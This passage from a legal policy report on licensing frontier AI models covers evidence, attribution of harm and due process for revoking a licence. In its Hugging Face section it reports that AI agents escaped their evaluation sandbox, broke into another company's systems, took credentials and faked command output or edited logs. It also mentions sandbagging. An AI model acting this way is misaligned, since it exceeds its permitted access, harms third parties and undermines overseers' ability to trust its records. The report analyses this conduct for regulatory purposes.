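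A developer would use *Columbia Falls* to argue that a simulated network is no guide to a real one. AISI's Zero Energy range had automated protection on its computers but no human defenders, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into. Help Net Security also notes that the network had no cloud services or real users, unlike most companies' networks. The test is still useful if the agency claims no more than it shows. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, cautioned that the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but thought it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British companies unaided. A court would be much readier to accept the narrower claim than the broader one as a reason for a licence decision.

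*Gulf South Insulation v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983) shows the risk of relying on small or unrepresentative samples. The Commission had banned a foam insulation that gave off formaldehyde. A federal appeals court in New Orleans set the ban aside, partly because the Commission had based a precise estimate of cancer risk on a single experiment with about 240 exposed rats. The Commission had also measured fumes in homes it had not chosen at random, many of them occupied by people who had complained. An agency that tested Model M only on the kind of network the model was known to beat would also be relying on an unrepresentative sample.

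In *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2007), the regulator had used a statistical model of crash risk to justify letting lorry drivers drive for 11 hours a day. The appeals court in Washington struck down the limit because the regulator had not revealed how the model worked in time for anyone to comment, and had not explained important parts of it. Courts also need a supporting record before they defer to an agency, and the Pentagon had only a thin one for its blacklisting of Anthropic.

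### If a jury has to decide

An agency that wants to fine the developer may face a jury. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that defendants have a right to a jury trial when the SEC seeks civil penalties for securities fraud. If that right extends to fines under an AI licence, the agency has to prove its case from the beginning. Jurors would decide for themselves whether Model M completed 50 runs, whereas a judge reviewing the record asks only whether a reasonable person could have reached the agency's finding.

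The judge would first decide which expert evidence the jury may hear. *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993) made federal judges responsible for keeping out unreliable science. They consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, whether standards govern its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended this duty to testimony from engineers and other technical experts. Since December 2023, the federal rule on expert evidence has expressly required the party calling the expert to show that the opinion is more likely than not to be reliable.

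Many AI tests would not easily satisfy that list. The agency can calculate how often Model M would cross the threshold by chance, but nobody has good figures for how often a model that passes a simulated exercise would succeed against a real company. Test designers also replace their exercises as models improve, which leaves other laboratories little time to repeat the results. A judge might well exclude METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because METR itself would not vouch for it.

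*Daubert* does not apply at agency hearings. The APA lets the agency receive any oral or documentary evidence, though it should exclude what is irrelevant or repetitive. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), an expert told a disability hearing how many suitable jobs existed but refused to hand over the private surveys behind her figures. The Supreme Court held that her testimony could still count as substantial evidence, although a refusal may make an expert less convincing. In an ordinary federal trial, the other side could demand the data beforehand, and an expert who withheld it would risk exclusion. Someone who ran the test would also normally have to testify and answer the developer's questions, unless the written test report fell within a hearsay exception such as the one for official investigations.

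The agency could therefore lawfully revoke Model M's licence based on a test result and then fail to collect a fine based on the same result. If it might want to do both, it should publish the test protocol and have at least one outside laboratory repeat the test before relying on the results.

### Classified tests and trade secrets

Officials have good reasons to keep parts of a test secret. Scale AI, a private company that partners with CAISSI, keeps the data for its 600-question chemistry benchmark away from models so that officials can trust the results, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The GAO withheld its prompts to prevent copying. It also concealed which chatbot produced which result. A regulator could not do that in a licence case, because the developer has to know that the evidence concerns its own model.

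The US government has been much more secretive under Executive Order 14409. It finalised its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but has not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. De Mooy contrasts this with export control, where officials have long published technical limits, such as the length of encryption keys, and classified only their methods of assessment. A similar approach would suit trigger A, with the threshold made public and the live tasks kept secret.

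Courts let the government rely on classified evidence, but the company must get the unclassified evidence. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind-farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. The appeals court in Washington held that the company should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it. In *Al Haramain v. Treasury* (2012), where the Treasury had frozen a charity's assets, a federal appeals court in California went further. Where the government could do so safely, the court expected it to offer an unclassified summary or let a lawyer with a security clearance see the secret material.

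For Model M, the agency could give the developer the score, the scoring rules and a description of each step, and let a cleared lawyer and a cleared engineer inspect the full logs. Without the engineer, the developer would have trouble spotting problems like the leaked password or the misconfigured router. The government should also avoid relying entirely on secret evidence. It filed classified evidence in *TikTok v. Garland*, but the Supreme Court based its decision on the public record alone.

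The developer has secrets too, including its weights and training methods, and will worry that officials might leak them or rivals might obtain them through a lawsuit. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority, and courts can limit who sees them during a case. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker's safety data could be property, so the government might owe compensation if it disclosed data it had promised to keep confidential. It owed nothing for data the company had submitted knowing that the law allowed disclosure. An AI licensing statute should therefore specify from the start what the agency may publish and what it may show to outside experts.

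### What belongs in the evidence file

An AI regulator could adapt the safety case, a format used in other dangerous industries to set out the reasons and evidence for believing that a particular use of a system is acceptably safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into a scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The developer normally writes it, and reviewers treat the system as unsafe until they find the argument convincing. Critics think that safety cases can create false confidence, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that they work.

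Which side bears the burden of proof would matter a great deal in court. The APA normally puts it on whoever proposes an order, but Congress can provide otherwise. If the developer had to prove with 95 per cent confidence that Model M's true success rate was below half, 3 successes in 10 runs would not be enough, because the confidence interval reaches 65 per cent. The developer could meet the burden with ten runs only if the model succeeded no more than once. Shifting the burden to the developer would make revocation much easier, but it would also take some safe models off the market.

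If the burden stays with the agency, it can use the same format to argue that a trigger was met. For trigger A, the file should contain:

- the exact version tested, identified by a digital fingerprint of its weights, with the safeguards, software and token budget used, and proof that customers had that version;
- the protocol, dated before the first run, with its rules on valid runs, cheating and human help;
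- complete logs of every run, including failed and interrupted ones, with a reason for each run left out;
- the count, its margin of error, and the result under other reasonable scoring rules;
- the reasons for thinking that success indicates real danger, and the ways in which the exercise was easier or harder than a real attack;
- checks for sandbagging, such as a comparison with the developer's internal results; and
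- the developer's objections, the agency's answers and the results of any retest, all from before the decision.

Suppose Model M completes 58 of 100 runs, and the developer objects that five of the successes relied on a leaked password. With complete logs, the agency can identify those five runs, close the leak and repeat the runs under the protocol. Even if the model fails all five, it has completed 53 runs, and the trigger is met.

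## Attributing a harm to a model

Trigger B requires the agency to show that Model M materially contributed to an incident that killed at least 10 people or cost at least $100 million. No test score can set it off. The agency has to establish attribution, which means showing that a particular model, or its developer's conduct, brought about a particular harm. This takes all four of the following findings: the harm occurred, someone used this model, the model made a difference, and the licence holder is answerable for the result.

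### Where attribution fails

Sometimes the harm itself is in dispute. James Gates sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped his wife plan to poison him. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that prosecutors had charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence. A regulator would have to prove that the plot existed before it could attribute the plot to a chatbot.

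Proof that someone used a particular model usually depends on logs. The developer may have deleted them, and it will have none if the attacker ran downloaded weights on a private computer. An attacker may also use one model to find a security flaw, another to write the code that exploits it and a third to run the attack. If someone downloads a model, retrains it to stop it refusing requests and merges it with another, experts may disagree about whether it is still the same model.

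Even with perfect logs, the developer can argue that its model made no difference because the user could have found the same information elsewhere. Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with the other tools available, and it depends heavily on which tools count. If five companies' models would all give a poisoner the same answer, each company can say that removing its own model would have changed nothing. California's frontier AI law blocks that argument. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information only if it is publicly available in similar form from a source other than an AI model of the same general kind.

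The developer may also argue that someone else is responsible. In ordinary negligence law, a criminal's deliberate act can break the chain of causation between a company's carelessness and the victim's injury, unless the crime was foreseeable. A woman suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A developer that publishes its model's weights would make a similar argument about whoever removed the safeguards.

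### How much causation a statute requires

Someone suing for damages must normally prove that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's product or conduct, and that the connection was close enough for the law to recognise. Congress can require less proof of causation in a licensing statute, and courts pay close attention to the statute's wording.

In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a man died after taking heroin with several other drugs. The dealer faced a minimum of 20 years in prison if the death "results from" the heroin, but no expert could say that the man would have lived without it. The Supreme Court held that "results from" required but-for causation, and pointed out that Congress could have written "contributes to" instead. A railway injury statute, by contrast, covers harm that results "in whole or in part" from the employer's negligence. In *CSX Transportation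 v. McBride* (2011), the Court held that this wording covers an injury if negligence played any part in causing it, however small.

The phrase "materially contributes" in trigger B falls somewhere between the two. It probably does not require proof that the disaster would not have happened without Model M, but a trivial contribution would not be enough. Congress should let the agency define this term, among others, by regulation.

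Even under a weaker causation requirement, the agency still needs some evidence that the model made a difference. If there is a direct comparison between people who had the model and people who did not, courts already have a way to use it.

### The probability of causation

Suppose 100 of 1,000 attempted cyberattacks succeed when the attackers have a model, and 50 of 1,000 succeed when similar attackers do not. The ratio of the two rates, known as the relative risk or RR, is 2. About 50 of the 100 successes would have happened anyway and the other 50 are extra, so the chance that the model caused any one of them is 50 per cent. In general:

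probability of causation = (rate with − rate without) ÷ rate with = 1 − 1/RR

A relative risk (RR) of 1.5 gives a 33 per cent probability of causation, and an RR of 3 gives 67 per cent. At an RR of exactly 2 the probability is 50 per cent, so "more likely than not" requires an RR above 2.

A federal appeals court in California applied this reasoning in 1995, after the Supreme Court sent *Daubert* back to it. The families blamed their children's birth defects on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The court said they had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk, and they lost because their experts could not.

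The formula gives an average for a group, and evidence about a particular case can raise or lower that figure. Chat logs showing that an attacker failed for a week, asked Model M for help and succeeded an hour later would be stronger evidence than the average. The formula also assumes that the two groups are otherwise alike, and that the model never causes an attempt to fail that would have succeeded without it.

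An RR can also understate a model's influence. If a model lets attackers do in a month what would have taken a year, a study that counts successes after two years may find an RR close to 1. A rate per attempt also leaves out people who would never have tried without the model.

### Applying the formula to a biology trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of comparison the formula needs. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks in a laboratory to work alone on five tasks that together modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI models. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers, which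 normally screen out dangerous requests, switched off.

The main outcome was finishing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2 per cent), against 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The trial had too few successes to rule out a large effect in either direction. After the trial, Hong and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely.

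| Result | RR | 95% interval | Probability of causation at the estimate | At the top of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, as counted | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 | None | 62% |
| All three core tasks, as modelled | 1.32 | 0.69–2.35 | 24% | 57% |
| A typical task, as modelled | 1.42 | 0.74–2.62 | 30% | 62% |

An RR below 1 makes the formula negative, so the result is no evidence that AI caused any of the successes. An RR of 1.42 gives a 30 per cent probability of causation, well short of more likely than not. If the uncertainty in that estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 13 per cent chance that the true ratio is above 2.

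These calculations only illustrate the method. The trial measured success at laboratory tasks and involved no actual harm. It used models from mid-2025, so it is a poor guide to what newer ones can do. Participants could also switch between three companies' models, so the estimate describes the effect of having access to any of them. It cannot show what would have happened if a regulator had withdrawn one company's model and left the others on sale.

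The choice of legal rule can still reverse the result. When nuclear weapons workers develop cancer, the US decides whether to compensate them by estimating the probability that radiation at work caused it. Congress resolved doubts in the workers' favour, so a claim succeeds if the upper 99 per cent confidence limit of that probability is at least 50 per cent. The estimate for a typical laboratory task would pass that test, since the top of its 95 per cent interval is already 62 per cent. A licensing statute could adopt a similar rule, but it would then take many models off the market on weak evidence.

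A regulator also has less reason than a court to insist on a ratio above 2. A court awarding damages has to decide whether the defendant caused this plaintiff's injury. If Model M made attacks 1.42 times as likely to succeed, about 30 of every 100 successful attacks would have failed without it, though nobody could say which 30. Even if every victim lost their lawsuit, an agency whose job is to prevent attacks would still have good grounds to act.

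### What the Hugging Face logs proved

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was much easier to attribute, because both companies had logs. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that autonomous AI agents had broken into part of its systems. The company used more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct what the agents had done and which credentials they had taken. But it could not yet tell from its own logs which model was behind the agents, or even whether it was a commercial model that someone had tricked or one that anyone could download.

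OpenAI linked the intrusion at Hugging Face to its models through its own records, almost by accident. On 19 July an alert about its internal systems led the company to investigate a cybersecurity evaluation. The next day it found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because the intruder had taken them. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face had also seen the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account in its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

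OpenAI attributed most of the intrusion to a research model that it had never intended to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Investigators from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), puts GPT-5.6 Sol's share of the activity at roughly 5 per cent in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The investigators were not paid, but they relied on data that OpenAI supplied, almost all of it from one week. Under their agreement with the company, the investigation also did not cover the extent of the security breach.

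The public knows that OpenAI's models were responsible mainly because OpenAI investigated and admitted it. The admission is good evidence because the company had strong reasons to prefer another explanation, and Hugging Face's matching records support it. A company that wanted to hide its role could have said nothing. If a criminal had used downloaded weights instead, no developer would have had matching records to find.

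The other findings were also unusually simple. No human had told the agents to break in, so nobody could argue that a criminal user's own choice was to blame, and OpenAI was both the developer and the operator.

Even this case would probably not have met trigger B if GPT-5.6 Sol had held Model M's licence. Nobody died, and Hugging Face did not put a price on the damage in its disclosure. OpenAI could also argue that the research model would have carried out most of the attack alone. The agency could respond that one GPT-5.6 agent ran its own commands on a separate Hugging Face server, using a method the research model's agents had already worked out. Those commands contributed to the attack, but it would be hard to call them a material contribution to $100 million of damage.

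### What courts have decided about chatbots

Chatbot lawsuits have come closest to testing AI causation in court, but by late November 2026 no court appeared to have decided, after hearing the evidence, that a chatbot caused a death. Judges had mostly ruled on whether cases could continue. In *Garcia*, the Florida case about the teenager who died by suicide, the judge let most of the claims proceed in 2025. At that stage she had to assume the mother's allegations were true. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could consider causation.

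On 13 April 2026 Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in San Francisco, refused to dismiss a suit against OpenAI by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother and then himself. OpenAI argued that the suit duplicated one his mother's estate had already brought in a California state court. Seeborg disagreed, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, partly because whether ChatGPT caused the killing and whether it caused the suicide were not necessarily the same question. He did not decide either question. A regulator would face the same problem, since evidence that a model deepened a user's delusions does not automatically prove that it led him to attack someone else.

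OpenAI's defences show which arguments a licence holder would use. When the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company, it blamed his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, Hindustan Times reports. In suits over a mass shooting in Canada, it told a federal court that it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to report a patient's credible threats (Field, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*, 2026). In the FSU shooting case, it asked the Florida court to dismiss amended claims from victims' families (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 25 November 2026).

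Much can remain in dispute even when the conversations survive, as in the case of Wan Bowen, a software engineer with severe epilepsy. Her parents allege that ChatGPT gave her a schedule for stopping her medication over about 25 days. She died about two days after her last dose, and the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. People with epilepsy sometimes die this way while taking their medication, so to apply the formula, an expert would need the death rates among similar patients who did and did not stop a drug that quickly. The parents would also have to show that she would not have stopped without the schedule.

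John Wihbey, a media professor at Northeastern University, doubts that these cases will reshape the industry as the tobacco settlements did, because it is "not that easy to prove" how a technology harmed a particular person (quoted in Homeland Security Newswire, *Can an AI Chatbot Be Held Liable in Cases of Death?*). His caution seems right for suits over individual deaths, but it applies less to the suits that eight state attorneys general filed separately against OpenAI on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). State consumer protection laws often let an attorney general seek penalties for deceptive conduct without proving that it injured anyone in particular, so any claims based on those laws may avoid the hardest causation questions.

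### Logs, and what to presume without them

A licence condition on logs should specify what the developer must record for each session, which could include the model version, the account, the commands the model issued and the outside addresses it contacted. Hugging Face and OpenAI used details of this kind to match their investigations. The developer should keep the logs where the model cannot alter them. Agents had deliberately faked the output of a command in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts that Greenblatt and the other investigators examined. Those fakes were obvious trials, and the investigators saw no successful change to the original transcripts, but agents had also edited other logs they could reach.

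Logging everyone's conversations intrudes on their privacy. OpenAI made that objection in 2025, when a judge in a newspaper's copyright suit ordered it to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The Constitution also limits how officials can collect the records. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, because a hotel had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before it complied. An AI licence should give the developer that chance, with an order to preserve the logs until the review ends.

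Outside investigators could check what the developer hands over. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents. It would have the power to demand documents and testimony, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has asked AI companies to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of serious incidents, and outside experts run the models involved. METR's plan needs only the companies' consent, but an agency that may have to prove its case against an unwilling developer needs the legal powers Arnold and Llerena propose.

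If the developer has not kept the logs, the law could presume what they would have shown. The California Supreme Court did something similar in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), after a father and son drowned in a motel pool and nobody saw how it happened. The pool had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign that state law required as an alternative. The court made the motel prove that its breach had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A missing log similarly deprives investigators of evidence.

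A federal agency probably cannot shift the burden of proof on its own. The Labor Department used to award benefits to sick miners when the evidence was evenly balanced. In *Director v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled that this violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which put the burden of proof on the miners. Congress has more freedom to shift the burden. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining* (1976), the Court upheld a statute that presumed a miner's black lung disease came from mining if he had worked in the mines for at least ten years. The employer could rebut this presumption, and the Court required only a rational connection between the proven fact and the presumed one.

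The European Union has gone further for compensation claims. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A court must presume that a product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. If the claimant shows a defect and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. The directive entitles only individuals to compensation, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it.

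If the required logs are missing and other evidence, such as a suspect's paid account, points to Model M, Congress should probably let courts presume that the suspect used the model, but not that it made a difference. Missing logs are much weaker evidence that the suspect could not have managed without it. The statute should also presume nothing from the absence of logs that the developer could never have kept, because that would in effect ban the publication of weights without Congress having said so.

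Courts have a separate rule for when one of several defendants must have caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had fired towards a companion and one shot hit his eye. California's highest court made each hunter prove that the shot was not his, so that the injured man would not go without compensation. That reasoning does not apply well to revoking a licence. If either of two models could have written the malicious code, revoking both licences would compensate nobody and would penalise one developer whose model had not written it.

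### Acting without proof of harm

An agency can avoid most of these difficulties with a trigger based on the developer's conduct or the risk the model poses. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings before the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents had got round restrictions on internet access by 26 May. OpenAI acknowledges that on 27 June staff traced suspicious activity on the internal network to an evaluation, and that the team on call advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. A licence condition that required the developer to halt any test in which a model escaped its restrictions could have applied weeks before the attack. The agency would have needed only OpenAI's records to prove a violation.

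California requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents, but only those that involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The law also excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running when its models escaped their sandbox, so OpenAI had no duty to report the breach, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A regulator that waited for such a report would have lost the chance to preserve evidence.

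Such triggers let a regulator revoke a licence without proof that the developer hurt anyone. Regulators of medicines and aircraft have long had this power, and courts have accepted it. Developers will object to being penalised this way, and they have a point where the breach is trivial or the risk speculative, because revocation can destroy a business.

The nearest precedent is *Masters Pharmaceutical v. DEA* (2017). Masters, an American wholesaler, needed a federal registration to sell opioid painkillers. The Drug Enforcement Administration revoked it because the company had failed to report suspicious orders from pharmacies, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the revocation. The agency's case rested on what the company knew about the orders, and it did not have to trace particular pills to particular addicts. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to report accounts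 that repeatedly ask for help with malicious code, and enforce that duty without tracing an attack to any of those accounts.

Medicines law can also make the company prove that its product is safe. In *Rhone-Poulenc v. FDA* (1980), the same court upheld the withdrawal of DES, a cancer-causing hormone that farmers gave to cattle. The Food and Drug Administration first had to produce new evidence that raised serious questions about safety, but it did not have to identify anyone who had developed cancer from eating beef. The makers then had to show that the residues in meat were safe, and could not.

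An example from aviation supports the developers. In May 1979 an engine tore away from a DC-10 airliner in Chicago, and 273 people died. The Federal Aviation Administration suspended the aircraft's design certificate within two weeks, before investigators knew the full cause, and restored it in July. In their final report, investigators blamed damage from the airline's improper maintenance, although they also criticised weaknesses in the design. Suspension was defensible because another DC-10 might have had the same damage, but permanent revocation at that stage would have penalised the manufacturer largely for the airline's mistake.

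The same distinction between suspending and revoking a licence would suit AI. Evidence of serious risk should be enough to suspend Model M's licence while investigators find out what happened. Before revoking it, the agency should have to show either that the danger remains or that the developer broke an important condition.

### Proving trigger B

To settle the disputes about causation in advance, the statute or a regulation under it could provide that:

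- Model M materially contributes to an incident if it supplies or carries out an important step that the people involved could not readily have completed with tools other than frontier models;
- a user's crime, or a foreseeable change to published weights, does not prevent the trigger from being met; and
- if the developer has not kept logs that the licence required, and other evidence points to Model M, the agency may presume that someone used it unless the developer shows otherwise.

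Congress would have to enact the last of these itself, because of *Greenwich Collieries*.

Imagine that a gang steals $90 million from a payroll company, and the company spends or loses another $35 million on repairs and interrupted business. The total, $125 million, is enough for trigger B. The developer's logs show that one of the gang's accounts asked Model M for code to exploit a flaw in the payroll software, and the same code turns up on the company's server. The gang then uses an altered open-weight model to run the rest of the attack.

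To find out whether Model M made a difference, the agency recreates the company's network and has testers of similar skill attempt the robbery. They succeed in 24 of 100 attempts with Model M and 10 of 100 with ordinary hacking software. In both cases they use the open-weight model for the later steps. The RR is 2.4 and the probability of causation is 58 per cent. With so few attempts, the 95 per cent interval for the RR runs from about 1.2 to 4.8, which corresponds to a probability of 17 to 79 per cent. A court would probably uphold a finding based on this result and the matching code, because the trigger requires only a material contribution.

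The developer runs its own trial and finds that testers succeed in 20 of 100 attempts with a rival's frontier model. Relative to the rival's model, Model M has an RR of only 1.2 and a probability of causation of 17 per cent. The definition excludes the rival's model as an alternative, but without it a judge might accept this comparison. The developer could still object that the rival keeps its licence, and the agency would need to explain why it had acted against only one of two similar models.

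The case would be much weaker if the gang had also run Model M from downloaded weights. The developer would have no logs, the presumption would not apply, and the agency would depend on whatever the police found on the gang's computers. For a model with published weights, the agency would do better to rely on trigger A before release, since revoking the licence after a robbery would not recall copies already downloaded.

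## Giving notice and a hearing, and suspending in an emergency

An agency with good evidence that Model M has met a trigger can still lose in court if it withdraws the licence without hearing from the developer. Section 558(c) of the APA sets out the steps for withdrawing a federal licence. The Fifth Amendment's Due Process Clause adds a constitutional minimum by barring the federal government from taking away liberty or property without fair procedure. The Fourteenth Amendment puts the same limit on states such as California and New York.

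### The steps in section 558(c)

Before an agency begins proceedings to suspend or revoke a licence, it must tell the holder in writing which facts or conduct may justify the action. It must also give the holder a chance to "demonstrate or achieve compliance with all lawful requirements".

Suppose the agency believes Model M's developer reported an incident late, which meets trigger C. Its letter should identify the incident, when a safety employee learned of it and when the report arrived. The developer could then demonstrate compliance by showing that the employee learned of the incident a day later than the agency thought, or achieve compliance by filing the report and fixing whatever caused the delay. A letter that only expressed concern about the developer's reporting would probably not be enough.

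This second chance is harder to apply to triggers A and B, because a developer can set them off without breaking any rule. The agency could argue that there is nothing to comply with. The developer would answer that staying below the threshold is a requirement of the licence, so it may retrain the model and take the test again. Congress should settle the point in the licensing statute, perhaps by allowing one retest of a repaired version within a fixed period.

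Courts enforce these steps. In *Blackwell College of Business v. Attorney General* (1971), immigration officials withdrew a school's approval to enrol foreign students. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. treated the approval as a licence and ruled the withdrawal unlawful because the officials had not given the school proper notice or a chance to comply.

An agency may skip both steps if the breach was wilful, but courts define "wilful" differently. In *Goodman v. Benson* (1961), a case about a commodities trader, the appeals court in Chicago included careless disregard of the rules. In *Hutto Stockyard v. Department of Agriculture* (1990), the appeals court in Richmond required an intentional misdeed or neglect so gross that it amounts to one. If an employee forgot to send Model M's incident report, the breach might be wilful under the Chicago definition but probably not under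 the Richmond one. If a manager held the report back until after a product launch, the breach would be wilful under both.

The agency may also skip the steps where "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". Read literally, "interest" could cover almost anything, so an agency that relies on this exception should state in its order what could happen if it waited. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules provide a useful check by letting a licence holder ask for an immediate order to be set aside on the ground that it is based only on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error".

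The exceptions remove only the warning and the second chance, not any hearing that the licensing statute or the Constitution requires. Section 558(c) does not itself guarantee a trial-type hearing, so Congress should specify in the licensing statute what kind of hearing the developer gets.

Section 558(c) also keeps an expiring licence in force until the agency makes a final decision on renewal, provided the holder applied on time and the activity is a continuing one. The operator of Indian Point 2, a nuclear reactor near New York City, kept it running for about five years after its licence was due to expire in 2013, because the Commission had not finished reviewing the renewal. An AI agency therefore could not issue one-year licences and get rid of a developer by ignoring its renewal application. It would have to refuse the renewal with reasons, or suspend the licence if the model had become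 dangerous. Running an online service is plainly a continuing activity, but publishing a model's weights once may not be.

None of this would have helped Anthropic against the June 2026 export letter, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department from section 558.

### When a licence is a protected interest

The Due Process Clause protects a licence only if the holder has a property or liberty interest in keeping it. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court held that a property interest requires a "legitimate claim of entitlement", which comes from a source of law other than the Constitution, such as a statute. A lecturer whose one-year contract had run out had no such claim. By contrast, in *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Court held that Georgia had to give an uninsured clergyman a hearing before suspending his driving licence over an accident, partly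 because people may need a licence to earn their living.

Model M's developer has a strong claim of entitlement, because the agency can withdraw the licence only if one of three stated events occurs. A company still waiting for its first licence has a much weaker claim. Mark and Scher call due process concerns about approval rules negligible, but they advise regulators to define what a laboratory is entitled to and when the entitlement begins. They may be right about refusing a first licence, but they are too optimistic about revoking one on which a company has built its business.

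The agency might try to avoid the problem by making the licence revocable at any time and for any reason, which would probably defeat a claim to property. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), an American company had obtained court orders tying up Iranian assets, under Treasury licences that the government could revoke at will. President Carter cancelled the orders as part of the deal to free the American hostages. The Supreme Court held that the company had no property interest for which the government owed compensation. The company was claiming money rather than a hearing, but the same reasoning would probably apply to a claim for a hearing.

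A clause that keeps the triggers but denies the developer a hearing would not hold up in court. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), an Ohio statute protected a school security guard from being fired without good cause. Ohio argued that he also had to accept the limited procedure in the same statute. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that once a statute creates an entitlement, the Constitution determines what procedure is necessary to take it away.

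A freely revocable licence is also a poor choice for the agency. Without stated triggers for revocation, the agency would lose most of its protection against claims of vagueness and censorship. The developer could still rely on section 558(c), which has no exception for such licences, and could still challenge an arbitrary decision. Under *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), officials also may not withdraw a benefit because they dislike what the recipient said, even if nobody is entitled to that benefit.

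Customers usually have no right to a hearing of their own. When the government stopped paying a Pennsylvania nursing home to care for poor patients, many residents faced having to move. The Supreme Court held in *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980) that they could not demand a hearing, because the government had acted against the home and affected them only indirectly. A law firm that depended on Model M would face the same objection.

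### Weighing the cost of waiting

Once there is a protected interest, the court decides how much procedure the holder should get and whether it must come before the loss. The test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after considering medical reports and his written answers, and offered him an oral hearing only later. The Supreme Court found this sufficient. Courts applying the *Mathews* test weigh:

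- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it; and
- the government's interest, including the cost and delay of those safeguards.

In *Sutton v. City of Milwaukee* (1982), a case about towing illegally parked cars, Judge Richard Posner weighed the costs of a hearing before the tow against its benefits. The same comparison can be made for Model M with invented figures. Suppose a mistaken suspension would last 30 days and cost the developer $10 million a day, or $300 million. If giving the developer two days to reply would cut the chance of a mistaken suspension from 20 to 10 per cent, the reply is worth $30 million on average. If the danger is an attack that would cost $5 billion, waiting two days is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of the attack by less than 0.6 percentage points, since 0.6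 per cent of $5 billion is $30 million.

Nobody will know these probabilities precisely, and most judges would not attempt the calculation. But it shows why agencies may act before a hearing when the danger is serious, and why it is nearly always worth waiting for a reply that takes only a few hours.

*Barry v. Barchi* (1979) is the closest precedent for suspending a licence on a test result. John Barchi trained harness-racing horses in New York. After one of them raced, a urine test found a stimulant. State rules presumed that the trainer had drugged the horse or carelessly let someone else do it. Barchi protested his innocence, and two lie-detector tests supported him, but officials suspended his licence for 15 days.

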